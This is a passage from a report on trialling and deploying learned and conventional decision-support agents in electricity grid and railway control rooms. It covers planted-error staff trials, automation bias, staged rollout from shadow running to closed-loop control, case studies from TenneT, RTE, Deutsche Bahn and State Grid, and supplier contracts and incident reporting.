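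The design of a trial should also depend on the level of automation. Mussi and colleagues describe a possible arrangement for railways in which software reschedules trains by itself and supervisors adjust its priorities and delay thresholds. Supervisors would not approve individual decisions, so planting a single wrong recommendation would test little. The trial should instead let the agent's performance worsen gradually, for example by giving freight trains too low a priority, and measure how long supervisors take to notice and correct the setting.

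### Research at TenneT and in AI4REALNET

For a master's thesis in design, *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, Koster (2025) studied how grid staff might work with AI in TenneT's control room. Koster observed operators at work and used the GridOptions tool to simulate realistic congestion cases. The study explored how operators and software could make decisions together, rather than the software only giving recommendations, both in urgent situations and when staff have more time. Experts gave feedback on the resulting interface designs.

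Koster found control-room staff working with many separate systems and large amounts of data. When forecasts are wrong, staff have to search several of these systems for a remedy under time pressure. A trial on a simulator with a single tidy screen would therefore make the job look easier than it is. To measure how often staff detect errors, a network operator needs to plant errors and compare staff who use the tool with staff who work without it, because observation and expert feedback cannot provide that rate.

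The thesis also describes Hypervision, a vision of one AI-supported interface that would combine the separate tools and might become the only one operators use. Koster expects it to reduce the need for constant cross-checking between systems. This would save effort, but cross-checking also helps staff notice wrong readings. The signallers on the Cambrian line had no independent display to check against. A combined interface therefore needs a separate view of the original measurements, and the trial should include a fault that staff can detect only from this view.

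In a joint AI4REALNET workshop, representatives of RTE, TenneT, Deutsche Bahn, SBB and NAV Portugal described the decisions that operators face. Mussi and colleagues found that these decisions had much in common across electricity, rail and air traffic control, including time pressure, conflicting goals and the need to coordinate with others. The similarity supports using similar trial methods for grids and railways, but it is not evidence that staff perform better with an agent.

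Mussi and colleagues want people and AI to keep learning from each other, but acknowledge that real-world examples of such systems are still limited. Their article sets out requirements and research questions. An operator reading the results of AI4REALNET's validation campaigns should look for how many people took part, how experienced they were, how often they detected wrong advice and how long they took to take over. A high usability score would not make up for missing figures on these points.

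### What staff say and what they do

NESO found that operators are not apprehensive about useful AI. This should make it easier to recruit participants and introduce tools, but operators who are willing to use advice may not be good at judging it. Staff who welcome an agent may be the least inclined to question it, as the pilots' errors suggest.

Operators should ask trial participants how much they trust the agent and compare the answers with their behaviour. If trust rises from 5 to 8 on a ten-point scale while the share of the agent's errors that staff catch falls from 80% to 50%, staff like the agent more but have become a weaker safeguard against its errors. Staff may also say that they distrust the agent but accept its advice because they are too busy to check it.

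NESO reports that a support team usually has to run topology software and advise the control room, and that the software's interfaces are underdeveloped for control-room use. If a network operator plans to work this way, its trial should include the support team, because a dispatcher may question a computer's proposal but accept the same one from a trusted colleague who has not checked it.

### One answer, several options or criticism

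The simplest interface shows one recommendation with buttons to accept or reject it. It is fast, which matters when a line is close to its limit. But it also makes acceptance the easiest response, and staff can approve the recommendation without forming their own view.

An interface can instead show several options, as GridOptions does. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this discourages blind acceptance, which is plausible because choosing between a cheap plan and one with more margin requires some thought. But all the options may rely on the same wrong thermal limit, and a busy operator may take the first one. A trial can test for both problems by changing the order of the options and including cases where every option is bad.

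The agent can also criticise a plan a person has already made. Mussi and colleagues include this among the ways staff and AI can reschedule trains together, with the AI validating suggestions from staff. If a dispatcher proposed holding a regional train, for example, the software might warn that this would block a platform needed eight minutes later. This approach should do most to preserve staff's skills, because they have to understand the situation before they receive any advice. However, it takes longer, and staff may abandon a good plan because the criticism is wrong. The trial should therefore also include some deliberately wrong criticism.

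Having the agent criticise staff's plans looks best suited to day-ahead planning, and having it offer several options to decisions with perhaps an hour to spare. A single recommendation makes sense when there is no time for either. The operator should treat this as a hypothesis, and testing it takes many planted errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 80% in the share of errors that staff catch, the operator needs about 80 independent errors for each interface. It would therefore be sensible to compare two interfaces with enough errors rather than four with too few.

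The operator should test explanations in the same way, because a fluent account of why the agent chose an action can make a wrong proposal more convincing. For a switching action, staff probably gain more from seeing the calculated flows before and after it, the worst listed loss and the limits that the software used. Staff who see the limits may notice that one is out of date. The operator should show the same wrong proposals to one group with the explanation and to another without it, and keep the explanation only if it helps staff reject bad advice without rejecting more good advice.

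### Agents that warn of their own failure

An agent can help staff decide what to check by warning them when it is unsure. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe earlier work by Marot and colleagues on a grid assistant that raises an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its actions. The 2021 round of the Learning to Run a Power Network competition used this idea. Agents had a limited budget of alarms, representing the operator's attention, so they could not warn all the time. Artelys won the 2023 round because of its alerts.

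The competitions scored warnings automatically, and no dispatcher had to act on them. A correct warning is still useless if it arrives too late to act on or omits the location of the trouble. In a trial, the operator should give staff the same warning 10, 30 or 60 minutes before the predicted failure and measure how often they prevent it for each lead time.

Warnings can also make staff less careful when no warning appears. Suppose that staff catch 70% of bad proposals when they have no warning system. With one, they catch 95% of the bad proposals it flags but only 30% of those it misses. If the system flags 80% of bad proposals, staff catch 82% overall. If it flags only half, they catch about 63%, which is worse than having no system. The trial therefore needs some planted errors that come with a warning and some that don't.

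### Training and skill loss

The AI Act requires that people who oversee a high-risk system can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Telling them about it is unlikely to be enough. Training should let staff make this mistake in a simulator, see what they missed and try again. It should use the agent's actual failures from earlier tests and show which of the agent's data sources staff can check separately. The trial must then use new errors, or it will only measure how well staff remember the training examples.

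Staff can lose skills when the agent takes over the work that kept them in practice. Suppose a dispatcher used to resolve 150 cases of congestion a year and the agent now handles 90% of them. The dispatcher is left with 15, probably the hardest. If the operator decides that staff need at least 50 cases a year to stay competent, the other 35 have to come from simulator sessions or shifts with the agent switched off. The 50 is only an illustration, and the operator should adjust its own figure according to test results.

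Staff have to take those tests without the agent. They should solve a set of problems before they start using it, then comparable sets after six and twelve months. A group that continues with the old tools should take the same tests, because new equipment or a difficult winter can affect everyone's results. New recruits should first qualify without the agent, since they have no earlier skills to fall back on.

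Trial results also depend on how many people are on shift. If the agent reduces routine work, managers may want to run the control room with three people instead of four. But the fourth person may be the one who has time to read the agent's proposals, and a sudden handover will need everybody at once. A trial with four people does not show that three can cope, so the operator should repeat the handover tests with the smaller team before changing the roster.

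## Moving in stages from shadow running to live control

An agent that has passed its simulations and staff trials has never affected a real network. Operators should widen its authority in stages, so that each stage tests something the earlier ones could not. The table suggests criteria for the congestion and dispatching agents described earlier. The durations are judgements, and an operator should extend any stage that falls in a quiet period.

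| Stage | Enter when | Shortest duration | What to record | Who may stop it | Back a stage when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded days | The simulator reproduces past switching or train times | Three years of grid records, or one full railway timetable | Plans, checker results, results of staff and conventional software on the same days | Test team | It loses to conventional software (back to the developers) |
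| Shadow running | The agent does at least as well as staff and conventional software in replay | A year on a grid, six months on a railway | Live data, proposals, response times, alarms, what staff did | Control-room supervisor | It misses data faults or does clearly worse than in replay |
| Advisory mode | The checker has stopped every harmful proposal, and staff have passed their trials | A year | What staff saw, what they decided and why, the result | Any dispatcher | Staff follow a harmful proposal or approve proposals unread |
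| Closed-loop control of a few reversible actions | Every combination of the permitted actions is safe, and staff can take over in time | A year | Each command, its acknowledgement, the network before and after | Any dispatcher, the checker, an affected neighbour | The agent leaves its envelope, hands over late or causes a violation |
| Wider authority | Each added action has passed the earlier stages | No end date, yearly review | The same, plus staff skills and savings | The same | The same, or staff fail their tests without the agent |

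Most grid stages last a year because summer and winter strain a grid differently. Railways have disruptions all year round, so six months of shadow running may be enough if that period includes a timetable change. The operator should also require a minimum number of separate incidents, such as 30 congested days or 50 disruptions, because the agent could otherwise pass a stage almost untested after a mild winter.

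Stopping the agent and sending it back a stage are separate decisions. A dispatcher must be able to stop it immediately without giving a reason. The safety manager then decides whether it resumes or returns to the previous stage, using triggers the operator wrote down before the stage began. Nobody whose budget benefits from the agent's savings should authorise the restart.

Between advisory and closed-loop control, an operator can add a stage in which a person approves each action. This tests the route from the agent to the equipment while someone can still veto a command.

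### What shadow running cannot show

In shadow running, only staff act on the network. The measurements therefore show the effect of the staff's decisions, but not how the network would have responded to the agent's.

Suppose a line reaches 104% of its limit at 14:00. The agent proposes splitting a substation, but staff order a power plant to produce 30 MW less, and by 14:05 the line is down to 96%. This result shows that the redispatch worked, but not whether the split would have. The agent's next decision also starts from a grid that staff have already adjusted, so shadow running only tests first moves, never a sequence in which the agent builds on its own earlier actions. Yet the learned agents that Lehna and colleagues studied mostly failed after they had changed the layout of several substations. An agent in shadow running never reaches such a state by its own actions, because staff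 decide the layout.

The same thing happens on a railway. Once the dispatcher lets a train proceed that the agent would have held, the rest of the agent's plan no longer applies.

In shadow running, the operator sees the real outcome of the agent's choice only when the staff choose the same action. If the agent and staff agree on 800 of 1,000 decisions, the operator learns how those 800 turned out, but the agent can do better or worse than the staff only on the other 200.

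Simulation can fill part of the gap. Whenever the agent makes a proposal, the operator can start a simulation from the live state, apply the proposal and let the agent control the simulated grid for the next few hours. The simulation uses the demand and weather recorded on the real grid over those hours. However, the operator has to remove the staff's remedies from the data. If the recorded output of the power plant already includes the 30 MW reduction, the agent gets credit for relief that the staff produced.

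The result then depends on the simulator again, so the operator should keep checking the simulator during shadow running by simulating what staff did and comparing the predicted flows with the measured ones.

Shadow running is much better at testing the connection to live systems. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) warns that delays in sensors, communication and computing can make a command arrive too late to work, and that lost messages or worn equipment can stop it from being carried out properly. Shadow running reveals late data and slow computing, but not lost commands, because the agent sends none. Before closed-loop control, the operator can send test commands to a breaker that technicians have isolated from the grid and require an acknowledgement of each one.

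### Measuring whether the advice helps

Advisory mode produces real outcomes, but staff choose which proposals to follow, which can distort the results. Deutsche Bahn's *KI in der Disposition für eine modernere Bahn* (2024) gives an example from ADA-PMB, an assistant for dispatchers at its infrastructure manager. The assistant detects conflicts between trains and suggests, for instance, the order in which they should join a line. In an evaluation in Frankfurt, dispatchers followed its suggestion in 70% of cases. Following it improved the trains' "relative position" by 100 seconds compared with choosing a different order.

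The dispatchers may have rejected the suggestions mainly in difficult situations. If trains lost 50 seconds in easy cases and 150 seconds in difficult ones whether or not dispatchers followed the suggestions, the comparison would still show a gain of 100 seconds. An operator can avoid this problem by switching the tool on during randomly chosen shifts and comparing delays across all of those shifts, including cases where dispatchers ignored the suggestions, with delays on the other shifts.

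The operator should also judge each plan twice, once against the forecast the agent had and once against what happened. A plan that was sensible at 18:00 may fail the next afternoon because the wind forecast was wrong. An agent whose plans often fail for that reason needs more margin, even if each plan was the best available at the time.

### Choosing the first closed-loop actions

The first actions an agent takes in closed loop should be ones that staff can undo within minutes, whatever has happened since. Connecting a capacitor usually meets this condition, but splitting a substation may not, because later changes on the grid can make it unsafe to close the coupler again. On a railway, staff can reverse a change in train order only until the first train passes the last place where the other could overtake it.

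The area should be small enough for the operator to check every combination of permitted actions in advance. If a voltage agent can switch three capacitors in or out, there are eight combinations. The operator can test all eight against the forecast and its contingency list, and forbid closed-loop control on days when any of them would break a limit. On the remaining days, the grid stays within its limits even if the agent chooses badly every time, as long as the forecast and the grid model are right. Ten devices have 1,024 combinations, which is still manageable. Forty have more than a trillion, which is too many to check, so safety then depends on the policy and the checker.

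A trial period contains few actions. An agent that acts twice a week acts 104 times in a year. If none of those actions causes harm, the operator can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3% of actions are harmful. That may be acceptable for switching a capacitor, which staff can reverse, but not for an action that could start a cascade of failures.

The agent should begin live control on weekday mornings, when its support staff are at work, and move to nights and weekends later. Any action or substation the operator adds should start in shadow running, while the agent keeps its existing authority.

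Some actions may always need a person's approval. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods* lists core grid dispatch as unsuitable for safe reinforcement learning at present, because the agents may occasionally break limits, and methods based on an explicit model of the grid give firmer assurance. The review lists topology optimisation as suitable. Switching a major line on a transmission grid is both topology optimisation and core dispatch, and the objection to core dispatch should take precedence.

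### Learned agents connected to real control rooms

Developers installed a prototype voltage agent in the control centre of Jiangsu Electric Power Company, part of China's State Grid. According to *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation*, it exchanged data with the energy management system every five minutes and produced control actions in less than 20 milliseconds. That speed has little value when new data arrive so infrequently. The evidence that the agent works comes from numerical studies on snapshots of the real grid. The published summary does not report any commands reaching equipment, so the installation is evidence only of shadow running.

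*Perspectives on Soft Actor–Critic (SAC)-Aided Operational Control Strategies for Modern Power Systems* (2025), by researchers at two Chinese universities and State Grid's Zhejiang company, describes a similar prototype in an unnamed provincial control centre. An AC power-flow calculation checks each suggested action using current data before anyone implements it. This is sensible, but the paper also bases its claims of effectiveness on case studies. In both projects, developers periodically update the agents with live snapshots, so each update would need its own tests.

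Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) describes a pilot of a reinforcement learning agent in Xinchang County. On 12 June 2026, solar output rose so high that power flowed backwards through the local grid. The agent reportedly ended the reverse flow by ordering hydropower units to halt and adjusting the operation of two 35 kV lines and three 10 kV lines.

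If Xinhua's report is accurate, a learned agent has controlled real grid equipment. But Xinhua is a state news agency reporting on a state company's project, and it does not mention whether a dispatcher approved the commands, how often the agent has acted or what it did wrong. The equipment is on distribution lines, which deliver power locally, so a mistake would normally affect far fewer people than one on a transmission grid. Xinhua also reports that the area's renewable energy consumption rate rose by about 32% in a year, but without a comparable area that had no agent, nobody can tell how much of the rise came from the agent rather than from weather, new equipment or better forecasts.

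Other Chinese grid agents have no part in live control. *China Southern Power Grid unveils AI to plan grids in 10 minutes* (Shein, 2026) describes one that drafts distribution network plans, including risk assessments. Engineers have time to review such a plan before anyone builds or switches anything.

Learned agents have a longer record in industrial plants. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods* describes how a DeepMind agent chose cooling settings for Google's data centres every five minutes, and a local control system checked and applied them. Later experiments in two commercial buildings cut energy use by about 9% and 13%. Operators in China installed an agent that adjusts combustion in four coal-fired power stations. Combustion efficiency rose by at most 0.52% in experiments lasting 60 to 90 minutes.

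None of the deployments in the review controls a transmission grid, and the review concludes that the technology has so far been confined to small, low-risk systems. The cooling agent is still a useful precedent for closed-loop control with a separate check. It is much weaker evidence about the consequences of failure, because staff can switch a building that gets too warm back to its old controls while they investigate.

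In the United States, Shi and colleagues described practical use in grid operation as still "nascent" in 2024. Their New England tests ran only on a network model.

### Advice at TenneT and Deutsche Bahn

TenneT's GridOptions has reached advisory mode with conventional search. Its first version covers part of the Dutch 110 kV grid with nine controllable substations, and opens at most three busbar couplers at once. Viebahn and colleagues designed it to calculate the flows for every arrangement within those limits, discard most of them, combine the rest into plans for the whole day and run AC contingency analysis on the 20 to 30 most useful.

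In practice, this took too long. Operators would also have had to understand unfamiliar plans every evening before using them. TenneT therefore began with a fixed shortlist. The software tests the same plans against each new day's forecast, and the team updates the list perhaps once a month, after studying many past days and discussing new plans with the operators.

An operator could use the same arrangement for a learned agent's first months in advisory mode, letting it choose only from actions that staff have already studied. This would make bad proposals easier to recognise, but it would not show whether the agent can find remedies that staff would have missed.

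Deutsche Bahn presents two of its dispatching aids as AI, which makes them easy to confuse. ADA-PMB advises the infrastructure manager's dispatchers. It relies mainly on mathematical optimisation, and machine learning supplies hints that speed up the calculation. It began on part of the Berlin S-Bahn, the city's suburban railway, in October 2020. Pilots around Frankfurt, Stuttgart and Munich followed by October 2023.

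The other aid, KI Dispo, combines reinforcement learning with simulation. It advises train companies' dispatchers, who look after connections, vehicles and passengers and have to agree changes with the infrastructure manager. It can show them the effect of a decision up to an hour ahead. Deutsche Bahn states that the dispatcher "retains full authority to act", so KI Dispo is at the advisory stage. The tool that advises the infrastructure manager is mostly conventional rather than learned.

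Global Railway Review's *Deutsche Bahn expands use of artificial intelligence to improve punctuality* (2021) describes a tool for the Stuttgart S-Bahn that simulates several ways of handling a breakdown at about 100 times real speed. At that rate, an hour of traffic takes 36 seconds to simulate, so a dispatcher could compare five options in three minutes. A Deutsche Bahn board member said the tool had raised punctuality during breakdowns by up to three percentage points in initial tests. That figure is the best result, and without the number of breakdowns or a comparison group, an infrastructure manager cannot work out what to expect on its own network.

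### Closed loop at RTE, and the plan for Stuttgart

The French transmission system operator RTE has let software act on its network instead of only advising operators, but this software does not learn. Its zonal automaton uses model predictive control. It uses an explicit model of its zone to calculate the best series of actions over a short period, carries out the first one, then recalculates with new measurements. Engineers can inspect the model and the limits, which they cannot do in the same way with a trained policy.

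Parisot (2025), in *New Zonal Adaptive Automaton (NAZA)*, places the automaton between two other layers. Above it, a control centre looks at the whole grid, from days to minutes ahead, and sets the automaton's targets. The automaton takes corrective action within seconds in a zone of about ten substations at 63 or 90 kV. Below it, protection equipment acts within milliseconds as a last resort. *Model predictive control framework for congestion management with large batteries*, an early account of RTE's plans, explains why the work is divided this way. The local controller would send orders to batteries and power plants every five seconds but had no forecast, so a higher-level scheduler had to handle the N-1 analysis and prepare the batteries in advance.

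Parisot showed the automaton in operation in October 2025, and it sends its orders without a person approving each one. This is strong evidence that a transmission system operator will accept closed-loop control in a small zone, at a lower voltage, with other layers above and below, but it is not evidence that the operator would accept a trained policy there. An operator that wants to find out could run a learned agent in shadow mode alongside a controller of this type and compare the two on the same zone.

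RTE's experience also suggests testing the controller together with the telecontrol network before any closed-loop stage. *Use of co-simulation for zonal congestion management systems to assess the resiliency* (2026) describes two platforms that link simulators of the electric network, the telecontrol network and the controller. The French controllers use the existing telecontrol network to send orders to reduce generation, and the platforms were built to find out whether that network is suitable and whether another design would cope better with failures. A learned agent needs the same test because, for example, if an order to reduce generation arrives 30 seconds late, the agent may detect no effect, send a second order and cut twice as much as necessary.

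The most ambitious railway plan is for Stuttgart, where Digitale Schiene Deutschland intends to use its AI-based traffic management system from 2029, starting on the extended main line of the S-Bahn. The trains will drive themselves under a driver's supervision, with digital interlockings and no trackside signals. So far, prototypes have demonstrated basic functions on a small section of a simulated network, so the system has not yet reached the first stage in the table.

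If the system spends six months in shadow running and a year in advisory mode, it must receive live data by mid-2027 to control trains from the start of 2029. Automatic driving may help, since trains that follow their calculated speeds closely are easier to predict. But a busy main line is a risky place to begin, because one bad decision there can delay trains across the whole network. The infrastructure manager could start with decisions at the outer ends of the line or during quiet evening hours.

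| Installation | Method | Highest stage shown | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiangsu voltage agent | Learned | Shadow running | Its developers |
| Xinchang dispatch agent | Learned | Commands to local equipment, approval unclear | State news agency |
| KI Dispo | Learned, with simulation | Advisory mode | Deutsche Bahn |
| ADA-PMB | Mainly optimisation | Advisory mode | Deutsche Bahn |
| GridOptions | Conventional search | Advisory mode | TenneT and its partners |
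| RTE's zonal automaton | Model predictive control | Closed-loop control | RTE |
| Stuttgart traffic management | Learned | Planned for 2029 | Digitale Schiene Deutschland |

All performance figures for these installations come from the organisations that built or use them. An operator considering a similar product should ask to see the underlying records, or visit the control room and ask dispatchers how often they use the system.

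### What NESO's survey says about cost and time

NESO's survey covers topology software in general, most of it conventional. Thirteen transmission system operators have live tools, mainly for operational planning. No operator or vendor has a mature tool that is fully embedded in its other operational systems, and only a few operators have begun to implement machine learning. Use by 13 operators is therefore evidence of demand for topology software, but very weak evidence about learned agents.

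NESO found few direct cost figures, so it based its estimates on similar systems. Vendors charge an estimated £1–5 million a year for software that relieves overloads using the DC approximation. Full automation would probably cost £50–100 million over several years. Research on the missing capabilities would take 15 to 20 years to reach the market if funded at £0.5–1 million a year, or 5 to 10 years if funded at more than £5 million a year.

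Balancing the British transmission system cost £2,506 million in 2023/24. NESO already uses one or sometimes two prepared switching actions at a time, and estimates that considering two or three would save another 1–3% of that cost. It puts the saving at £75 million a year, the top of that range, which would let full automation pay for itself in 8 to 16 months of operation. If the saving were 1%, or £25 million a year, it would take two to four years.

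One tool in North America reportedly saved $100 million in congestion costs, although NESO does not name the operator or the period. University studies suggest that costs could fall by as much as 50%, but this would require long computing times and more simultaneous switching than a control room could carry out.

Under the recommended timetable for Britain, a first version for overloads, with a dedicated support team, would be ready by March 2028, and the complete system by April 2036. An operator should be suspicious of a supplier that promises to install a learned agent with closed-loop control within a year, unless the agent's task is very small.

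Nor should the operator credit a learned agent with savings that conventional software could also achieve.

### One network model, and people to maintain it

The agent, the checker and the energy management system need to use the same names and connections for every breaker and line. Suppose technicians rebuild a substation and renumber breaker 17 as 18. If the list that translates the agent's choices into commands still uses the old numbers, the agent can choose the right action and operate the wrong breaker. A checker that uses the same list will not detect the error.

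The operator should therefore keep one master model and generate the others from it. An automatic nightly comparison can confirm that each breaker the agent is permitted to operate exists in every model, connects the same equipment and has the same status. The operator should suspend any actions affected by a mismatch. On a railway, the comparison also has to cover track layout, platform lengths and speed restrictions.

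The model must also include practical facts that a simulator can ignore. Viebahn and colleagues found that staff wanted to see which elements they could not switch remotely. A plan that requires someone to drive to a substation is useless if the line will overload in ten minutes. GridOptions also draws each substation the same way as the energy management system, so staff do not have to translate between two diagrams.

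According to NESO, implementation labour makes up about 70% of the total cost of ownership in systems comparable to topology software. An operator that budgets mainly for a licence is likely to run out of money before the tool is connected.

Support also has to be available whenever the agent has closed-loop authority. Covering one post around the clock takes at least five people, since a week has 168 hours and each person works about 35. If the operator can afford support only during the day, the agent should have closed-loop authority only then.

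### Supplier disclosure, liability and incident reports

Before shadow running begins, the supplier should disclose what data and simulator it used to train the agent, which situations the agent is known to handle badly, and every incident other customers have had with it. The contract should require notice before any update and let the operator test the agent independently and keep the logs. It should also let the operator keep using the frozen version if the supplier goes out of business. If a supplier refuses to disclose failures, its agent may still be suitable for replay, where a failure does no harm, but the operator should not give the agent authority over equipment.

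A contract can shift some of the cost of a mistake to the supplier, but the operator is still responsible for running a secure network. If the contract caps the supplier's liability at its annual fee of £2 million and a wrong action causes £50 million of damage, the operator or its insurer has to bear the other £48 million. Before closed-loop control begins, the operator should find out whether its insurance covers decisions that no employee approved.

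The operator also needs to make clear who is responsible for decisions in the control room. In advisory mode, a dispatcher who accepts a proposal makes the decision, but the operator should judge the dispatcher by the information on screen and the time available. In closed loop, the manager who authorised the agent's operating limits should answer for its actions within them. A dispatcher who stops the agent in good faith should not have to justify the lost savings, or dispatchers will hesitate to stop it.

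A further problem for an infrastructure manager is that its decisions favour one train company over another. Deutsche Bahn says that ADA-PMB's solutions comply with non-discrimination rules. A learned agent that minimises total delay could repeatedly hold the same company's trains because they are slow. At every stage, the manager should record each company's delay as well as the total, and be able to explain any persistent difference between companies.

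Operators should report near misses internally from the first day of shadow running. These include harmful proposals that the checker stopped, late handovers and commands that received no acknowledgement. For each one, the system should automatically save the agent's version, the data it received, the checker's calculation and what staff saw. Investigators cannot reconstruct a decision if the agent's inputs have been overwritten.

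Sharing these reports would help every operator, because each agent takes so few actions. Ten operators whose agents each acted 104 times in a year would have 1,040 actions between them. If none caused harm, and the agents and grids were similar enough to count together, the 95% upper limit on the share of harmful actions would fall from about 3% to 0.3%. Grids differ too much for that calculation to hold exactly, but the other nine operators could still learn what to test next from a failure at one.
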